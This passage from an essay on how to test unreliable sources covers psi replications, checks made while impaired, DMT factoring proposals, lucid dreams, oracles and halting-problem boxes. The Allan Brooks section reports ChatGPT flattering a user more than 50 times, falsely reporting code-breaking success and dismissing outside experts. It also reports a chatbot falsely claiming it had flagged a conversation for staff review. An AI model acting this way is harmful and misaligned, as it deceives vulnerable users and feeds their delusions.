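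Not all of the safeguards worked. James Kennedy, a researcher, audited the project after publication and found several departures from the plan. In an August 2023 correction, Kekecs and colleagues acknowledged that the public website had not tracked changes to the software as they intended. The server kept overwriting its record of who logged in. The computing auditor worked at the same university as one of the laboratories and had published with its head. In at least five sessions, experimenters restarted the program after a crash when they should have stopped.

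Kekecs and colleagues think that these slips hardly matter for a result at chance, but could have cast serious doubt on a positive one. That seems right, because tampering with the software to produce hits should have led to extra hits, and there weren't any. If the result had been 53%, a sceptic would first have asked about the missing login records. A checker who hopes for a success therefore needs better records than one who expects a failure, and she has to keep them before she knows the result.

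Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project*, repeated the experiment online with 26,483 people and added a control that neither Bem nor the Transparent Psi Project had used. They ran the whole procedure again with a random number generator making the guesses, and it scored at chance throughout. A machine presumably has no foresight, so a score above or below chance would have meant a fault in the equipment or the analysis.

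The people didn't beat chance either. In the main part of the first study they scored slightly below it, at 49.48%. The registered plan had predicted only a score above 50%, and researchers who accept a deviation in either direction have two ways to mistake luck for an effect. Walleczek and colleagues treated the low score as a new hypothesis and registered a larger study to test it, rather than announce that psychic powers had made people avoid the right answer.

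The second study also came out low, at 49.65% of 127,000 guesses. A result at least that far from 50% would happen by luck only about 13 times in 1,000. If Walleczek and colleagues had stopped there, an odd effect would apparently have passed a fair test. But in their third study, with 217,800 guesses, the score was 50.07%, which is well within the range of luck. They can't say what caused the earlier result, but they consider a statistical fluke or an undetected error more plausible than a psychic effect.

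## What if the checking is itself part of the hallucination?

The researchers in these trials compared answers with targets while awake and sober, but someone who tests a source alone may have to do it during the experience. Suppose a woman with a high fever sees an angel, who tells her that 87 times 93 is 8,051. She works it out on an envelope and gets 8,051. The product is really 8,091, but she has misread the 9 as a 5. Or perhaps she has dreamed the whole calculation, including the envelope.

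She could do the sum again, but she might dream that too, just as Fales's sleeper might only dream the pinch that seems to prove him awake. She has to make every check with the mind she doubts, so each check seems to need another to confirm it, and she can never finish.

### Checks that fail separately and checks that fail together

This regress would be fatal if a check were worthless until another check had confirmed it. But a check that sometimes fails can still be useful. Suppose the woman has three checks, and each would pass a wrong answer 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will pass the same wrong answer only one time in 1,000:

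0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The checks may also fail together, though. Suppose there is a 2% chance that her fever makes everything she compares look like a match. The chance that a wrong answer passes all three checks is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

or about 2.1%. With ten checks it is 2.0%, and with a thousand it is still 2.0%. Seven extra checks remove less than a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the shared fault would bring the figure for three checks down to 1.1%.

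That 2% includes the possibility that she is dreaming everything. She can make it smaller but never eliminate it, and its size depends on ordinary facts such as her temperature.

If the check fails and she gets 8,091, either the angel or her arithmetic is wrong, and she shouldn't rely on either until she knows which.

### Moving the check out of the impaired state

To reduce the shared fault, she has to do part of the checking somewhere the fever can't affect it. There are several ways to do this, and they protect against different mistakes.

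| What she uses | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol written beforehand | Changing the question, or accepting a worse answer than she would have accepted when well | She may forget the protocol or decide that it no longer applies |
| A record made at the time | Memory altering the question or the answer later | She may write down the wrong thing, unless a device does the recording |
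| A machine | Slips in arithmetic, and seeing a match because she hopes for one | Somebody has to enter the right numbers and read the display |
| Another person | Misreading the record or the display | The other person may have caught her enthusiasm, or she may imagine the other person |
| Herself, later | Anything that wears off, such as a fever or a drug | She may not have recovered as fully as she thinks |

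She can combine them. She writes down the angel's two numbers, and a week later, when her temperature is normal, she asks a friend to multiply them on a calculator and read out the result. Her fever can still ruin the test, for example by making her handwriting illegible, but it can hardly produce a false pass, because a calculator will not give 8,051 for 87 times 93.

### Asking the beings on DMT to factor a number

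The test in the cactus person story comes from a real proposal by Rodriguez, which puts the check outside the experience in the same way.

1. Before taking the drug, the person memorises a number that is the product of two primes, without knowing the primes.
2. During the experience, they ask the beings for the factors.
3. They remember one factor and bring it back.
4. Once sober, they divide. If the number is 11,111 and the answer is 41, the division gives 271 exactly, so one factor is enough.

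The drug can affect only the second and third steps. A mistake in either will nearly always produce a miss, because a forgotten or garbled factor won't divide the number. If the person judged the answer during the experience instead, the drug could easily produce a false pass.

Rodriguez wanted a number that no ordinary person could factor alone but that people could remember while intoxicated, so his examples are short. One is 23,467, which is 31 × 757. Anyone who tries dividing by the primes in order will reach 31 on the eleventh attempt. A volunteer could do that in a few minutes before the session, and then a correct answer would show very little.

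Even if the number were harder, a success might not come from the beings. Rodriguez allows that the drug might have expanded the person's own mathematical ability. To rule this out, one of his variants uses two people. The first gives the beings a number that nobody else knows, and the second visits them later and returns with a factor. If the second person never learned the number, they can't have factored it themselves, however gifted the drug made them. In another variant, a single person asks the beings to hold back the answer until the next visit, to test whether their world continues to exist in between. The second person in the two-person test could still have overheard the number and factored it at home, so one success wouldn't guarantee an objective reality, although Rodriguez thinks it would.

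*Testing the Spirits* describes an informal test by James Kent, a former magazine editor who has long doubted that the beings exist. He asked a DMT elf for a prime factor of 23,788 and got a vision of an "undulating Twinkie on rotating lotus, squirting". A correct answer would have shown nothing, because the number is even and 2 is obviously a prime factor. The failure doesn't show much either. *Testing the Spirits* suggests that the spirits may not know mathematics, or may think there are better questions, such as how to heal somebody.

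In *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*, Gwern works out what a convincing version would require.

- **The number has to be long.** By 2009, people had factored a challenge number called RSA-768 with about 2,000 years of computer time, and a large company could do far more. Gwern therefore wants at least 800 digits.
- **The person has to memorise it.** This is the easy part. Trained people can learn 800 digits in an hour, and Gwern guesses that a beginner would need about 30 hours of practice.
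- **The person has to remember to ask.** Gwern found no data on this for DMT and had to borrow a figure from research on dreams. *Testing the Spirits* raises the same difficulty, since there is often a lot going on at once.
- **The person has to bring the answer back.** The factors of a number have about as many digits between them as the number itself. In 2015 the record for memorising digits spoken at one per second was 456. Gwern therefore considers a 400-digit number instead, and expects its largest prime factor to have about 200 digits.

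Even the shorter version seems too long for the time available. At one digit per second, reciting 400 digits takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds, and hearing 200 takes another 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The total, ten minutes, is twice the five minutes or so that people spend among the beings. Some of the volunteers Rodriguez quotes thought the beings could read their minds, which might save time, but it would be unwise to design a test that depends on that.

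Multiplying two primes to make the number doesn't work, because the person would already know the answer. A correct answer for a published challenge number would suggest theft or hacking, as Gwern says of the RSA numbers. He wants a "nothing-up-my-sleeve number", which is made by a rule that outsiders can check, so they can see that nobody built it from known factors. One option is 2 to the power of some large prime, minus 1. Numbers of this form take only a few seconds to say, and mathematicians have proved that many of them are not prime without finding any of their factors. The answer might still be too long to remember.

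### Doing a planned task in a dream

Gwern borrows his figure from the sleep researcher Stephen LaBerge, who studied lucid dreams, in which people know that they are dreaming. Most of a sleeper's muscles are paralysed during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most lucid dreams happen, but the eye muscles still work. LaBerge asked people to move their eyes in an agreed pattern once they were dreaming lucidly. Gwern reads the results as showing a verified signal on roughly a quarter to a third of nights, and he assumes that people on DMT would manage to ask their question about as often.

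*The new science of sleep* describes a later experiment that tested whether dreamers were really doing what they signalled. People asleep in a brain scanner used eye movements to signal that they were about to clench their left hand in the dream, and then their right. The researchers found that the dreamers' brain activity clearly matched the activity recorded when people clenched their hands while awake.

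In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (2021), Konkoly, Appel and colleagues asked sleeping people questions. Laboratories in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands tested 36 people, who had practised the method but didn't know what the questions would be. One 19-year-old, who had had only two lucid dreams before, heard "8 minus 6" and answered within three seconds by moving his eyes left and right twice.

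The researchers asked 158 questions after dreamers had signalled that they were lucid. The dreamers answered 18.4% of them correctly and 3.2% incorrectly. The people rating the recordings couldn't agree on the response to another 17.7%, and 60.1% got no response.

The dreamers were clearly not guessing. They gave 29 correct answers and five wrong ones, whereas guesses at the sums, which had at least four possible answers, would have been wrong about three times as often as right. The researchers also put 379 questions to sleepers who showed no sign of lucidity, and got one correct answer and one wrong one. However, all 29 correct answers came from six people.

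Some dreamers misremembered the exchange when they woke up. One man saw flashes of light that spelled out "4 minus 0" in Morse code and correctly answered 4, but afterwards he insisted that the question had been "4 plus 0". Another correctly answered "5 minus 2" but later thought the question had probably been "6 minus 3". He had dreamed that he was lying in the sleep laboratory doing sums, and he got the answer right even though he didn't know he was dreaming.

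These results are evidence that an altered mind can do some things reliably. People can carry a plan into a dream, take in a question and work out a simple answer. But subtracting 6 from 8 is much easier than memorising a 200-digit factor, and what works in lucid dreams may not work on DMT. The false memories also show why the record has to be kept outside the dreamer's head. Konkoly and colleagues knew which question they had asked only because they had recorded it.

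### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

A dreamer can wait until morning to find out whether an answer was right, but the pilot Aisha has to decide while she is still in the air. She has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices from her altitude reading that she may be short of oxygen. Philosophers call that reading higher-order evidence because it bears on how well she is thinking rather than on how much fuel she has.

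The example comes from *Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008). Elga thinks the pilot should become much less confident, even if the altitude has not affected her and her sum is perfect. She has evidence that she may have reasoned badly by her own standards, and she can't tell from the inside whether she did. Elga quotes a warning to pilots that a lack of oxygen can make them feel more confident and relaxed than usual. Rodriguez takes some comfort from volunteers who said they felt "lucid and sober" among the beings, but a pilot in danger might say the same.

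In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen compares such a pilot to a judge in her own case. He argues that when she assesses how reliable her reasoning is, she has to leave out the reasoning in doubt.

Once she has set the sum aside, she can estimate how often someone in her position would be right, and many philosophers think her confidence should match that estimate. Pilots at Aisha's altitude get such sums right half the time, so she should be about 50% confident. Suppose another pilot is flying lower and has only a 30% chance of being short of oxygen. If she would be right 50% of the time when impaired and 99% of the time otherwise, her confidence should be

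0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.843

or about 84%. She doesn't have to throw her conclusion away, but she can't keep her original 99% either.

Some philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on higher-order evidence describes a "steadfast" view, on which Aisha should keep believing both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. Her altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. The gauge readings haven't changed, and she has interpreted them correctly. If she lowers her confidence, she moves away from the truth because of a warning that doesn't apply to her. A perfectly rational thinker who heeded such warnings would do this repeatedly.

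The rule that people should heed these warnings can also undermine itself. Suppose Sam believes the rule, then gets evidence that he is bad at judging such rules. The rule now seems to require him to doubt it. But if he stops following it, he loses that reason for doubting it.

Christensen accepts that heeding the warning leaves a person's beliefs imperfect. In another of his examples, a pilot called Amelia knows that exactly one of Karla and Kayla was born in May, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola were. She correctly works out that if Karla was born in May, so was Layla. Then she notices that she is flying high enough that lack of oxygen may be impairing her reasoning. Christensen thinks she should become less sure of the conclusion, though she has no reason to become less sure of the two facts. But the facts guarantee the conclusion, so under the laws of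 probability she should be at least as sure of it as she is of the two facts together. Lowering her confidence in the conclusion alone can break that rule, but he thinks it is still the more rational choice.

The steadfast view is right about what the gauges show, but it is poor advice for someone who can't tell whether she has read them correctly. Of 100 pilots at Aisha's altitude who have finished their sums and feel sure, about 50 are wrong. If the rule is "keep your conclusion if you reasoned well", all 100 will think it allows them to stay confident. Whatever Aisha should believe, she loses little by radioing the ground, or by descending and doing the sum again.

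This kind of doubt needs a limit, because someone who distrusted all her reasoning would also have to distrust the reasoning that led her to do so. According to the encyclopedia, Christensen and the philosopher Katia Vavova distinguish two rules. Under the first, people should lower their confidence whenever they *lack* independent grounds for trusting themselves, which brings back the regress and leads to doubt about almost everything. Under the second, they should lower it only when they *have* independent grounds for thinking they are mistaken. By the second rule, the woman with the fever should doubt her sum while her temperature is high, but a week later the bare possibility that she is still dreaming is no reason to doubt the calculator.

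A specific chance of error gives you more reason for doubt than the bare possibility of error. Elga imagines learning that somebody tossed a coin while you slept and, if it landed tails, put your brain in a vat and fed it the experiences you would have had anyway. You should then be seriously unsure whether you are in the vat, and it would be unreasonable to conclude that the coin must have landed heads. Similarly, a man who knows that he has often felt sober while still drugged has a real reason to wait longer before he checks anything.

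### Allan Brooks asks for a reality check

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about the number pi after watching a video with his son. Within days he believed he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. The conversation took up about 300 hours over three weeks. Hill and Freedman (2025) analysed it for a New York Times investigation, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

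Brooks had doubts all along, and he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. It reassured him every time. If it would have done so whether or not the discovery was real, its reassurance was no evidence that the discovery was real, however many times he asked.

Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT began by writing real programs to break codes, but when these made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks had not finished high school and couldn't tell that the reports were false. He wrote to security experts, and almost none of them replied. ChatGPT told him his findings were too serious for them to answer, and so treated a failed outside check as further support for the discovery.

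*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes a user who realised that ChatGPT had been reinforcing his delusions and complained through ChatGPT itself. The chatbot told him several times that it had flagged the conversation for people at OpenAI to review, which it had no way of doing. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, knew of no such function, but found the messages so convincing that he began to doubt himself. He asked the company, which confirmed that the function didn't exist.

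Other people were a mixed help. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who responded with enthusiasm. They had only ChatGPT's account, so their agreement was hardly independent of it. His older brother visited, saw the state he was in and told him to snap out of it. Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, which explained at length why his brother was wrong.

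A typo could have warned Brooks. Futurism reports that the theory was originally called "chronoarithmics", and that when he typed an "m" in place of the "n", ChatGPT adopted the new spelling. A colleague who understood the theory might have asked what had happened to "chrono", which refers to time. Brooks could then have tested ChatGPT by deliberately contradicting the theory and seeing whether it objected. If it had agreed with that too, he would have known that its agreement meant little, even without understanding the mathematics.

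Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally convinced him. In the New York Times account he turns to it at the end, but Milton adds that he had tried it before. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, it would be the work of an almost unprecedented mind. On 24 May he started a new chat and asked neutrally how likely such a discovery was. This time Gemini put the chances at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent the next half hour relaying each chatbot's arguments to the other, until he could no longer believe ChatGPT.

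He needed more than a different company's chatbot. When the New York Times reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's chatbot Claude excerpts from the original conversation to continue, both went along with the delusion much as ChatGPT had. The fault was partly in the conversation, so any chatbot that continued it was likely to make the same mistake. Starting a new conversation doesn't guarantee a reliable check either. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports a later test in which Gemini and Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT did not.

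Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks's judgement was impaired. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but the therapist who later treated him did not think he had been psychotic.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. She starts with even odds on a claim. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true piece at random, while a flattering one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up.

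Each piece of evidence changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of a false claim once she has seen twelve more pieces for it than against it (1.5¹² is about 130). With an impartial chatbot, this very rarely happened within 100 rounds. When every reply was flattery, it happened in half of the conversations. Chandra and colleagues then tried limiting the chatbot to true evidence, though it could still choose which evidence to show, and warning the user that it might be flattering her. Both measures helped, but even together they didn't remove the danger.

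The simulated user could consult only the chatbot, but Brooks could also consult other people. Milton reports that one cryptography expert answered Brooks's messages and sent him puzzles to crack with the new theory. A solved puzzle would have been a certificate, because the expert could have confirmed the solution without trusting Brooks, ChatGPT or the theory. Brooks could have stopped asking ChatGPT whether the discovery was real and waited for the expert to confirm a solution.

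## Do correct answers to test questions justify trust in the others?

Croesus tested the oracles because he wanted advice about attacking Persia. According to Herodotus, Delphi passed the test by describing the tortoise stew Croesus was cooking, so he asked it about the war. The priestess answered that if he attacked, he would destroy a great empire. The oracle of Amphiaraus, the only other one he trusted, told him the same. He attacked and lost his own empire. When he complained to Delphi, the priestess replied that he should have asked which empire the god meant.

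The prediction came true, so the oracle hadn't become less accurate since the test. But Croesus had tested it with a different kind of question, about something happening at that moment rather than in the future. Nobody could misread the answer about the tortoise, whereas the answer about the war fitted defeat as well as victory, and would have been wrong only if both empires had survived. Croesus could have tested the oracle better by asking who would win several wars between other people, then waiting for the results.

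In Deuteronomy, Moses gives the Israelites two rules for judging prophets. In chapter 18, he says that if a prophet predicts something in God's name and it doesn't happen, God did not send the message. In chapter 13, he says that if a prophet's sign comes true but the prophet then urges them to worship other gods, they must not listen to him, because God is using him to test them.

Under Moses' rules, one failed prediction is enough to reject a prophet, but a correct one isn't enough to accept him. That makes sense even to someone who doesn't share Moses' religion, because a correct prediction may show that a person knows something, but it doesn't show that he is honest or means well.

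Even a failed prediction can be open to dispute. In the book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but its people repent and God spares the city. By a strict reading of Deuteronomy 18, Jonah was a false prophet. A believer can answer that his warning had an unstated condition, but a false prophet could say the same about any failed prediction. It is safer to settle a prediction's conditions before its deadline.

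### Drawing the test questions at random

Correct answers to some questions can be good evidence about others if the tester chooses the questions well. Suppose a city cemetery has 10,000 graves with stones too worn to read, and a man says a spirit has told him what year each person was born. The burial register has the dates, but looking one up takes an hour. The tester asks the man to write down all his answers, then picks 59 graves at random and looks those up.

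If 5% of his answers are wrong, each grave she draws has a 95% chance of matching the register. The chance that all 59 match is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. If more of his answers are wrong, the chance is lower still. To be equally strict about an error rate of 1%, she would need to look up 299 graves, and for one in 1,000 she would need 2,995.

Her confidence afterwards should still depend on her prior odds. But she has learned something about the graves she didn't look up, because each was as likely to be drawn as the ones she checked. This is true however the man got his answers. If he secretly copied the register, no spirit gave him the answers, but a genealogist could still use his list.

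The test works only if the man can't treat the test questions differently from the rest. Here he can't, because he commits to every answer before the draw. A swindler can pass three tests by repaying three small loans and then disappear with a large one, because he knows which loans are the tests.

Random checks are also unlikely to catch rare errors. If the man is wrong about only one grave, he has a 99.4% chance of passing. One wrong grave hardly matters to a genealogist, but it matters a lot if somebody paid him to lie about it because an inheritance depends on it.

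### When nobody can check some of the answers

Now suppose that a fire has destroyed the register's pages for 2,000 of the graves, so the tester can check the man's answers only for the other 8,000. Even if she checks all of these and finds no mistakes, he could be wrong about every one of the 2,000, because he may have copied his answers from the surviving pages and made up the rest.

Mediums present the same difficulty. A medium may correctly describe what is in a dead man's desk and then tell his niece that he forgives her. The niece can check the desk, but someone else could have looked inside earlier and told the medium. She can't check the message of forgiveness, which is the part she cares about.

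It is sometimes reasonable to extend trust from one kind of answer to another. People who have tested a thermometer at a few temperatures trust it at others because they understand how it works. If the tester were sure that the man had never had access to the register or anything copied from it, his 8,000 successes would also be a reason to believe him about the burned pages. Apart from a leak, it is hard to think of a process that would give correct answers only for people whose pages happened to survive. So how much she can trust the unchecked answers depends on how well she has ruled out a leak.

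### A crystal ball in the desert

The halting problem, of whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, is an extreme case, because mathematicians can prove that no general method can check every answer. Turing's proof that no program can always decide this begins by supposing that one can. Somebody could then write a second program that uses the first to predict what the second will do, and then does the opposite. The second program runs forever if the first predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise, so the prediction is wrong either way.

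This argument doesn't rule out a black box, a device whose answers people can observe but whose workings they can't, that uses some physical process no computer can imitate. Leitsch and colleagues recall that in 1958 the logician Martin Davis asked how we could ever rule out that someone, perhaps visitors from space, might one day present us with such an "oracle".

In *Crystal Ball Theory*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, Friedman (2004) imagined that people had found a crystal ball in the Nevada desert, with a keyboard and a message from "Hyperaliens". A user types in a program of at most 100 instructions, and within moments the screen shows HALTS or DOES NOT HALT. The Hyperaliens guarantee the first 1,000 answers. They have sealed the ball in lead, and any attempt to break in will destroy its contents. Friedman asked how people could test it.

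In reply, Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, noted that the limit of 100 instructions avoids the usual conceptual objections to such devices. There are only finitely many programs that short, so a long enough list could hold all the right answers, although nobody on Earth could write it. He then gave the example of Goldbach's conjecture, unproved at the time, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt if it finds an exception. If the ball's answer is DOES NOT HALT, has anybody proved the conjecture?

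Friedman thought that, after suitable experiments, the ball's answer would be more convincing than anything known in science outside mathematics, though he put the word "proof" in quotation marks. In *Tangential Epistemological Comment*, the philosopher Hazen (2004) preferred to call the answer evidence. He compared it to hearsay, which a court may exclude even when it is more convincing than the eyewitness testimony the court admits. Similarly, the ball's answer might deserve more confidence than many published proofs without being a proof.

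The ball could sometimes help people find a real proof, if it accepted long enough programs. A user could write a program that goes through every possible proof in order and halts when it reaches one that proves Goldbach's conjecture. If the ball answers HALTS, the user can ask about the proof's first symbol, then its second, and so on, and check the finished proof in Lean. But if the conjecture is true and has no proof, this method fails, and the user has only the ball's answer to rely on.

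Chow (2004) imagined a second group of aliens, who warn people that the Hyperaliens are charlatans. They say the Hyperaliens have followed human mathematics closely, know everything people can verify, and have stocked the ball with the right answers to those questions. Such a ball would pass every test people could set, and all its other answers could be wrong. The second aliens offer to sell people an ordinary computer that is 10¹⁰⁰ times as powerful as ours. Chow saw no real difference between choosing to believe one group and choosing to believe the other.

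Friedman replied that people could ask the second aliens for a program that the ball gets wrong. That would help only if people could confirm the mistake. If the ball's answer is DOES NOT HALT but the program does stop, they can find out by running it, provided it stops soon enough. But if the answer is HALTS and the program runs forever, running it will never expose the error, because a program that hasn't stopped yet might still stop later.

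His other suggestion, to choose the test programs at random, is better, and Friedman later described what it might involve. Mathematicians agree on a family of interesting problems, one for each 100-digit binary number. Over many years, officials draw about 100 of these numbers at random and offer prizes for solving the corresponding problems. People eventually solve every one, though the solutions take a century on average and require some of the deepest mathematics ever done, and the ball turns out to be right each time.

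This is the cemetery test with much harder questions. If the ball were wrong about 3% of the family, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. But the test depends on people solving every problem they draw. If they gave up on 20, the ball's record would cover only problems that people can solve, and Chow's objection would apply to the rest. The result also covers only this family. Friedman acknowledges that it would be difficult to find families that include more of what people want to know, and that drawing short programs at random wouldn't work, since most presumably aren't hard.

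Chow agreed that people could use random questions to check whether a program stops within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, even though they could never run it for that long. But he doubted that any finite certificate could show that a program never stops. The later result MIP\* = RE doesn't remove this doubt, because it lets a checker verify only that a program does stop.

### Tests can refute the box but not establish it

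The argument of Leitsch and colleagues against a computable limit on the length of certificates also applies to proofs that a program runs forever, even if those proofs can be any length. If every program that runs forever had a proof that it does, a computer could run a program while searching for such a proof, and eventually either the program would stop or the search would find the proof. That would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. So in any fixed proof system that never proves a falsehood, some programs run forever and have no proof that they do.

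People can therefore test the box only on a limited set of programs whose behaviour they have worked out. A single wrong answer would prove that the box is not infallible. But if the longest program in the test had a million symbols, a fake would pass if it stored the right answers for all programs up to that length and showed DOES NOT HALT for every longer one. An ordinary computer can store any finite list of answers, so, as Davis points out in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006), no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one.

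Leitsch and colleagues also suggest timing the box. If it answered questions with very complicated proofs as quickly as easy ones, it would be behaving unlike any ordinary system that searches for proofs. But a box with the answers stored would do the same.

Nobody can test an adding machine on every sum either, yet people trust adding machines. A box that is supposed to give the answers to the halting problem is harder to check. Suppose a tester never stops testing a device and says after every answer whether she currently accepts it. She may change her mind as often as she likes and never has to be certain, but she must eventually settle on the right verdict. She can do this for an adding machine by accepting it until she finds a wrong sum, because she can work out every sum herself. *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* (Leshem, 2006) proves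 that no computable procedure can do the same for the halting-problem box.

The proof supposes that such a procedure exists and uses it to solve the halting problem without the box:

1. Put all programs in a fixed order. For the first hundred programs, say, write out every possible combination of "halts" and "does not halt".
2. Find out which of these combinations the procedure would accept if a box produced them.
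3. Do the same for longer and longer lists of programs. Beyond some length, the procedure always accepts the true combination. Leshem shows that all the combinations with any particular wrong beginning eventually drop out.
4. Wait until all the accepted combinations begin in the same way. That shared beginning gives the correct answers.

An ordinary computer could carry out these steps, so the procedure can't exist.

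### Dai's puzzle

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, tells a similar story about a reasoner that can never accept the box. Aliens give Earth a free sample of a halting box and offer to sell more. The best scientists can find nothing wrong with the sample, and many people want to buy one. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud won't allow the purchase. It assigns zero probability to such a box being real, so it concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

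Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise odds of zero, which is why Jaynes refused to start at zero with Mr Smith. The AI in the story starts at zero because it uses Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. This method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produces the observations, and gives more weight to shorter programs. No program can produce all the answers of a true halting box, so the box is not genuine under any of the method's hypotheses.

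Besides chance, the AI's hypotheses include programs that store a list of right answers and programs that run each test program for a very long time to see whether it stops. After enough successes, the AI should suspect a program of this kind. Finney (2005) suggested another ordinary explanation. If P equals NP and the aliens have found a fast method for NP problems, the box could answer any question whose answer people can check with a certificate. Finney found this much easier to believe than a true halting box.

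Dai's puzzle is that people would not completely rule out the box, however many ordinary explanations there were. Adding halting boxes to the AI's hypotheses doesn't solve it, because the AI would then give zero probability to a more powerful box that could tell whether programs that use halting boxes ever stop. The same thing would happen at every further level. Dai wondered whether nobody had yet found the right formal method, whether no such method exists, or whether our intuition is wrong.

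Dai (2009) returned to the problem in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the method doesn't need to assume that the universe is computable. It only has to predict as well as any computable way of reasoning. If human thinking is computable, that includes the reasoning of a person who believes in halting boxes.

Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) sets out the mathematics behind this reply. Each program acts as a forecaster that gives a probability for every new observation. The method averages these forecasts, giving more weight to forecasters that have done well. A forecaster's loss on each observation is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so it loses 1 if that probability was 1/2 and 2 if it was 1/4. If a forecaster starts with weight w, the average gives any sequence of observations at least w times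 the probability that this forecaster gave it. The method's total loss can therefore never exceed the forecaster's by more than −log₂ w. If w is 1/1,024, the method loses at most 10 more than the forecaster, however long the sequence is and whatever produces it.

The AI could therefore learn to act on the box's answers without ever believing that the box is a halting box. A commenter on Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) described how this could happen if the AI wants to predict when various programs will stop. One computable strategy is to consult the box first and assign zero probability of stopping to any program for which it answers DOES NOT HALT. If this strategy keeps doing better than the others, the AI gives it more and more weight and eventually relies on it.

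In 2009, Dai had found a case that this guarantee, which is about probabilities, doesn't cover. If the AI has to make definite guesses, an opponent with a halting box can work out each one in advance and make the opposite happen. The AI is then wrong every time, while someone who always guesses 0 is right whenever the AI guesses 1. Yudkowsky answered that the AI's probabilities would probably drift towards 50%, so it would hardly be worse off as measured by loss. He also doubted that an opponent who is always cleverer than the reasoner is a good test of anybody's beliefs.

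A more basic objection, which Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that no computer could run the method. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that always produces whichever observation the predictor considers less likely. The predictor would never learn to predict that program, even though the program is computable. So a method that matches every computable reasoner can't be computable itself. A computer with a halting box could run it, which is a problem for an AI that thinks such boxes can't exist.

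The reply is still a good account of how to use the box. Finney remarked that a box which solves every problem people give it is probably worth the money, whatever is inside. Someone who wants to know whether a program will finish by Friday can check the box's answer on Friday without deciding whether it is a halting box. But Davis's question about Goldbach's conjecture is different, because if the search for an exception never ends, no observation will ever confirm that. A method that learns only to predict observations therefore cannot learn whether to trust the box on that question.

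### Looking for contradictions

Someone who can't check whether an answer is true can still check whether it contradicts other answers. If a medium tells the niece that Anna was born before Bea, Bea before Carl, and Carl before Anna, the niece can tell that at least one of these statements is false. She would need other evidence, such as birth certificates, to find out which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied this idea to AI in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), because people may not be able to judge the answers of a system that is better than they are. They found that a chess program gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. The language model GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record. The researchers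 could see that something was wrong without knowing the best chess move or the right decision about bail.

Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues developed a way to measure such conflicts in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first party wins, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the second. Someone who sold it both tickets would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The size of this guaranteed profit measures how badly the forecasts conflict. Forecasters with more consistent predictions also tended to be more accurate.

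Those forecasters were trying to predict events, and carelessness could make their answers both inconsistent and wrong. Consistency is much weaker evidence about a source that may be carefully inventing its answers. A novelist can answer a thousand questions about an imaginary town without a contradiction. The same problem arises with agreement between sources. Croesus consulted two oracles that agreed about his war, and he still lost it. Friedman hoped to show that any two crystal balls that passed his tests would never disagree, but two balls whose answers came from the same list would also agree on its mistakes.

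A false answer from the halting box could pass any number of these checks. Suppose the box answers HALTS for a program that runs forever. The user asks whether it stops within a thousand steps, then a million, then a billion, and the answer is no each time. These answers never contradict HALTS, because the program might still stop later. If the box named a number of steps, the user could in principle run the program for that long and catch the error.

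Blum and Kannan's program checkers also compare a source's answers with one another, and they do guarantee the particular answer being tested. This is possible because mathematicians have proved, for certain problems, that a wrong answer will almost certainly conflict with the answers to suitable random questions, but nobody has such a proof for messages from the dead.

### When the source refuses the test

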